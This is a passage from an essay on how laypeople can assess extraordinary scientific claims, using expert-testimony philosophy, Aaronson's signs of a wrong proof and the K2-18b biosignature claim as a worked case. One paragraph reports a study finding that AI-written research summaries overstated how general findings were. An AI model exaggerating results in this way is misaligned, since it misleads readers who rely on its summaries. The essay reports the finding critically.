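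Goldman also reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people in one field read the same work and often learn from the same teachers. Pollock's assumption is especially risky when a claim is a few days old, since most commenters have seen only the original announcement.

### Anderson's criteria

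The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about novices. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she proposes that laypeople use a set of criteria to identify trustworthy experts and then check whether those experts agree. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leading researchers on the question. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud and misleading selection of data. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim without answering published refutations. Anderson applies the criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily do the same.

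Yet she also notes that public opinion on global warming differs from the scientific consensus. If the criteria are easy to apply, many people either don't try or apply them badly. Someone who already distrusts climate scientists can count research grants as a conflict of interest and treat peer review as a way of keeping out critics. Some philosophers object that applying the criteria takes expertise. A novice may not be able to tell whether a scientist has answered a refutation or merely replied to it, or whether an expert in a neighbouring field knows enough to comment.

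Despite this objection, the criteria are still useful in clear cases. A chemist who has never worked on superconductors is a weaker authority on LK-99 than someone who has studied them for 50 years. But Anderson's method works best for old questions that many experts have had time to consider, and an extraordinary claim usually attracts the most attention before experts have had that time.

### How well people do in practice

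In 2020 Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested whether laypeople could predict which studies would replicate. They gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 prominent social science findings. Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, and those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Laypeople's sense of what is plausible is therefore somewhat informative about human behaviour, which everyone has experience of, but few people have useful intuitions about a material like copper-doped lead apatite.

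Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US children's doctors, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from it. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did.

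The historians and students tended to stay on the page and look at its layout, references and official-sounding name. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what other people said about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The samples were small, but a later field study found that high-school students who had six lessons in the method improved more than students who had none.

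Looking up a claim online can backfire when the search results are poor. In five experiments published in 2023, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. The same risk exists in the first days after an extraordinary claim, because many of the pages a reader finds will repeat the announcement. It is probably better to search for what named specialists outside the team have said than to search for the claim itself.

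A non-specialist can also ask an AI system. Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one real and one with its results altered. The models picked the real one 81% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63%. This suggests that models can recognise which results fit a field's existing literature. Extraordinary claims fit that literature badly, so the same ability could lead a model to reject a real breakthrough.

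AI summaries have also exaggerated scientific findings. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined nearly 5,000 research summaries written by ten models. These were almost five times as likely as human-written summaries to overstate how general a finding was, and asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. Companies have since replaced those models with much stronger ones, so the exact figures are out of date. By November 2026, people using AI models could find problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof within hours.

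A system is more useful to a reader for finding a specific error to take to an expert than for giving a verdict. If it bases its verdict on news stories the reader has already seen, its agreement with them adds no evidence, just as an expert adds none by repeating someone else's opinion.

### Ten signs that a proof is wrong

Specialists also need quick ways to judge work they have no time to study. In his 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asks how to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading.

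Five of the signs take little mathematics to spot: the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use; they build on no earlier work; they spend a lot of space on standard material; they dwell on practical and philosophical consequences; and they promise a proof at the start but say at the end that their method "seems to work".

The other five signs require knowledge of the field. The authors may misunderstand the question, or their argument may conflict with a known impossibility result. The argument might also prove too much. For example, an argument that a hard logic problem takes exponential time must be wrong if it works equally well for an easier version that computers can solve quickly. The paper may start with technical details without presenting a new idea, or its methods may seem too weak for the problem. Aaronson compares a paper with weak methods to a friend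 who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing. He considers this sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one.

These signs are better at identifying bad papers than good ones. Aaronson guessed that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, and that 1 claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is right. A paper that fails the test then has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being right, but a paper that passes still has only about a 1 in 400 chance. Passing has probably become less informative since 2008, because authors can now use AI to typeset and polish their papers.

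Correct work can also show some of the signs. Aaronson names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, pioneers of quantum computing who wrote breakthrough papers without TeX. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists proved that a computer can quickly determine whether a number is prime. A commenter on Aaronson's post said their paper showed three of the signs, including a lack of new ideas and weak methods. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it and serious number theory behind it. Even informed readers can disagree about whether a sign is present, so the more technical signs are hard for a novice to use.

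Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper and would have looked terrible by these standards, but it passed the four Lean checks. Aaronson acknowledged in 2008 that computer-checkable proofs would remove the need for his signs, but hardly anyone wrote them then. One commenter asked whether this was "even seriously an option" for a difficult modern problem.

Aaronson used the signs to decide which papers to read, and warned that a paper with some of them could still be right. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) similarly describes its tests as an initial screen. A busy mathematician can reasonably ignore a paper that fails these tests, but someone who announces that the paper is wrong needs to identify an error.

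### Five questions to ask in order

A non-specialist can combine these ideas by asking five questions about a new claim:

1. What exactly do the authors claim?
2. What kind of claim is it, and how have similar claims fared?
3. Who independent of the authors has checked it, and what did they check?
4. What is the dullest explanation for the evidence?
5. What result would settle the matter, and when could it arrive?

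The order of the questions matters because a headline often combines several claims, and each can have a different record and need a different check. Asking about the record before looking at the details also makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison. The answer to the last question helps a reader judge whether waiting is likely to help. Sometimes the answer to the third question is enough, as when independent programs have verified a proof.

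### K2-18b in its first week

On 16 April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge announced possible signs of life on K2-18b. The planet is 124 light years away, 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as massive. When it passes in front of its star, some starlight shines through its atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can measure the resulting pattern.

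**What exactly did the paper claim?** The University of Cambridge's *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system* reported the chemical fingerprints of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both. On Earth, living things such as marine plankton make these gases. The technical paper, *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025), made the narrower claim that the data favoured at least one of the two gases at 3-sigma significance, and asked for more observations.

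The headline therefore depended on three claims. The pattern in the starlight had to be real, one of these gases had to be causing it, and something alive had to be making the gas. A generous reader who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones held, would have put the probability of life at one in eight. Madhusudhan told Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times* that it was in nobody's interest to claim prematurely that they had detected life. But in the press release he said that an ocean "teeming with life" best fitted the data.

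The press release explained three sigma as a 0.3% probability that the observations had occurred by chance. Many readers would take this to mean that the gas was 99.7% certain to be there. A reader who opened the paper could see that the figure came from comparing models with and without the gases. In the six main analyses, the data were 17 to 45 times more probable under the models with the gases. If a reader had thought the gases 1% likely to be there beforehand, even a ratio of 45 would raise that to only about 31%.

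**How had similar claims fared?** Nobody had ever confirmed a claim of life beyond Earth. Astronomers had also misread data from K2-18b before. In 2019 researchers inferred water vapour in its atmosphere from Hubble telescope data, but later observations with the more powerful JWST showed that methane had probably caused the signal. Madhusudhan's team had reported a weak hint of DMS in 2023, but Stephen Schmidt of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues had reanalysed those data and found no evidence of it, according to Scientific American's *Why Astronomers Are Not Sold on New Alien Life Claims*.

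**Who had checked the new result?** The team had processed the data with two separate programs and got matching results, which helped guard against programming errors. But both programs used the same six hours of observations, so any fault in the instrument would have affected both results.

The first outside check came on 22 April. Taylor (2025), in *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?*, tested whether the spectrum contained any clear features, whatever gas might be causing them. Taylor compared a flat line with simple bumps and dips, and in five of six tests found no evidence for anything more than a flat line. In the sixth, a curve with a bump and a dip at the wavelengths the original claim relied on fitted the data about three times better than the flat line, which is weak evidence for features.

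Taylor's test was cruder than a full model of the atmosphere and could have missed a complicated pattern. It also started from the Cambridge team's processed spectrum, so it did not independently check the processing. But Taylor also pointed out a weakness in the original analysis. The main model contained only four gases, and leaving out other possible gases made the evidence look stronger. When the Cambridge team included all 20 gases it had considered, the preference for DMS and DMDS fell to about two sigma.

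**What was the dullest explanation?** The dullest explanation was that the features were random noise, which Schmidt thought possible. Laura Kreidberg of the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy told *Nature* that the measurement was "really pushing the limit of what JWST can do". Another gas could also have produced the features. Even if DMS was present, it might not have come from life, since laboratory experiments had produced it without life and other researchers had reported it on a comet. The team itself said that an unknown chemical process might be responsible.

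**What would settle it?** The press release said that 16 to 24 more hours with JWST might bring the result to five sigma, the usual standard for a discovery. The original observation took just under six hours, so the extra time meant observing three or four more passes of the planet in front of its star, which happen every 33 days. More data could make chance an unlikely explanation, but would not show that life was making the gas. A reader could therefore expect to wait months, and probably much longer, for a decisive answer.

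By the end of the week, a careful non-specialist had good reason to think that the claim of life was probably wrong. They could reach this view without analysing a spectrum, because public sources contained the main alternative explanations and the result of an outside check. The hardest part would have been noticing that the 0.3% figure did not mean what it seemed to.

### What later analyses found

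More thorough checks weakened the claim further. In May 2025, *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* combined the new observations with the earlier JWST data, reprocessed the data with three programs, and found no statistically significant evidence for either gas. This was a better test than Taylor's because it also checked the data processing.

Three months later, *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) attributed the result to instrument noise. Astronomers group neighbouring wavelengths into bins to reduce random scatter. The Cambridge team's bins favoured DMS or DMDS, but with the paper's preferred bins, 87.5% of its analyses favoured neither. This strong dependence on a technical choice suggests that the original result was fragile.

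Luis Welbanks and colleagues tested 90 other gases, all hydrocarbons, and found three with at least moderate support, including propyne. Members of the Cambridge team replied in *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules* (2025) that most of the 90 might not be plausible on such a planet, and extended the search to 661 molecules. They concluded that DMS was the most likely explanation if the signal really came from the planet.

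Researchers still disagree. In March 2026, *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* explained the planet's atmosphere without DMS, while *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) called the statistical evidence for the gases highly disputed.

The Cambridge side has since made a better argument that the signal is not noise. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same analysis to ten planets. The team reasoned that if the instrument were creating the signal, similar patterns should appear whichever planet it observed. They found hints of complex molecules in K2-18b and two other fairly cool planets, but not in the other seven. They concluded that molecules were a more likely cause than noise, but that identifying them would take more observations.

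This is some evidence for a real signal, but a fault that varies between observations would not affect every planet. The survey also covered more than 150 molecules on each planet, giving over 1,500 combinations of molecule and planet. If each combination had a 0.3% chance of matching noise, four or five would match by luck, probably in clusters because many molecules have similar spectra. The survey included only one observation of each planet with this instrument. Seventeen months after the announcement, the analysis still lacked the extra data called for in the press release.

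The later work supports the doubts a careful reader could have had in the first week, especially about noise and other gases. It doesn't prove that K2-18b is lifeless or that the five questions always work. The same questions would also have raised doubts about the copper-oxide superconductors in their first week, even though that claim was true. But they would have pointed to a quick test that other laboratories could run, and a reader who waited for the results would soon have changed their mind.

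### Defer, suspend judgment or learn more?

Philosophers disagree about how far non-specialists should try to judge claims for themselves. The case for deference is that experts know more, and a novice who overrules them will usually be wrong. Tyler Burge goes further, holding that people may accept what anyone tells them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two experts disagree, since nobody can accept both views. Anderson would have people defer only to a consensus of trustworthy experts, which avoids that problem but doesn't help when there is no consensus.

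Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, questions whether experts deserve deference at all. He argues that they share much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not much more likely to be true. This is a reasonable warning about forecasts, and the neuroscientists who scored 63% at recognising real results did little better than chance. But it is a much weaker reason to ignore experts' knowledge of their own instruments. Superconductivity specialists saw within days that an ordinary magnetic material could explain the LK-99 video, while many enthusiasts did not.

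Suspending judgment is appealing when experts disagree and the reader has nothing at stake, because waiting does little harm. One commenter on Aaronson's post recommended giving any publicised proof a week or two. But suspending judgment shouldn't mean giving every open question a 50% chance. For K2-18b, it meant keeping the probability of life close to the low value the reader gave it before the announcement. Some people also can't wait. An editor has to choose a headline that evening, and a telescope committee has to decide whether the planet deserves more observing time.

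The remaining option is to learn enough to choose experts well. Douglas (2021) argues in *Science, Values, and Citizens* that people need to understand science as a continuing process of gathering and criticising evidence, rather than as a store of facts. This knowledge applies to many claims. Someone who knows why replication must be independent can ask whether a result about a superconductor or a distant planet has been independently replicated, without mastering either field.

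A little knowledge may tempt people to settle technical questions themselves. The amateur in the LK-99 discussion knew enough about electrical measurements to ask a good question, but not enough to see that an impurity could produce the same graph. Outsiders judge more reliably when they use what they learn to find out who has checked a claim, and leave technical questions, such as the choice of wavelength bins, to people who have worked with the instrument.
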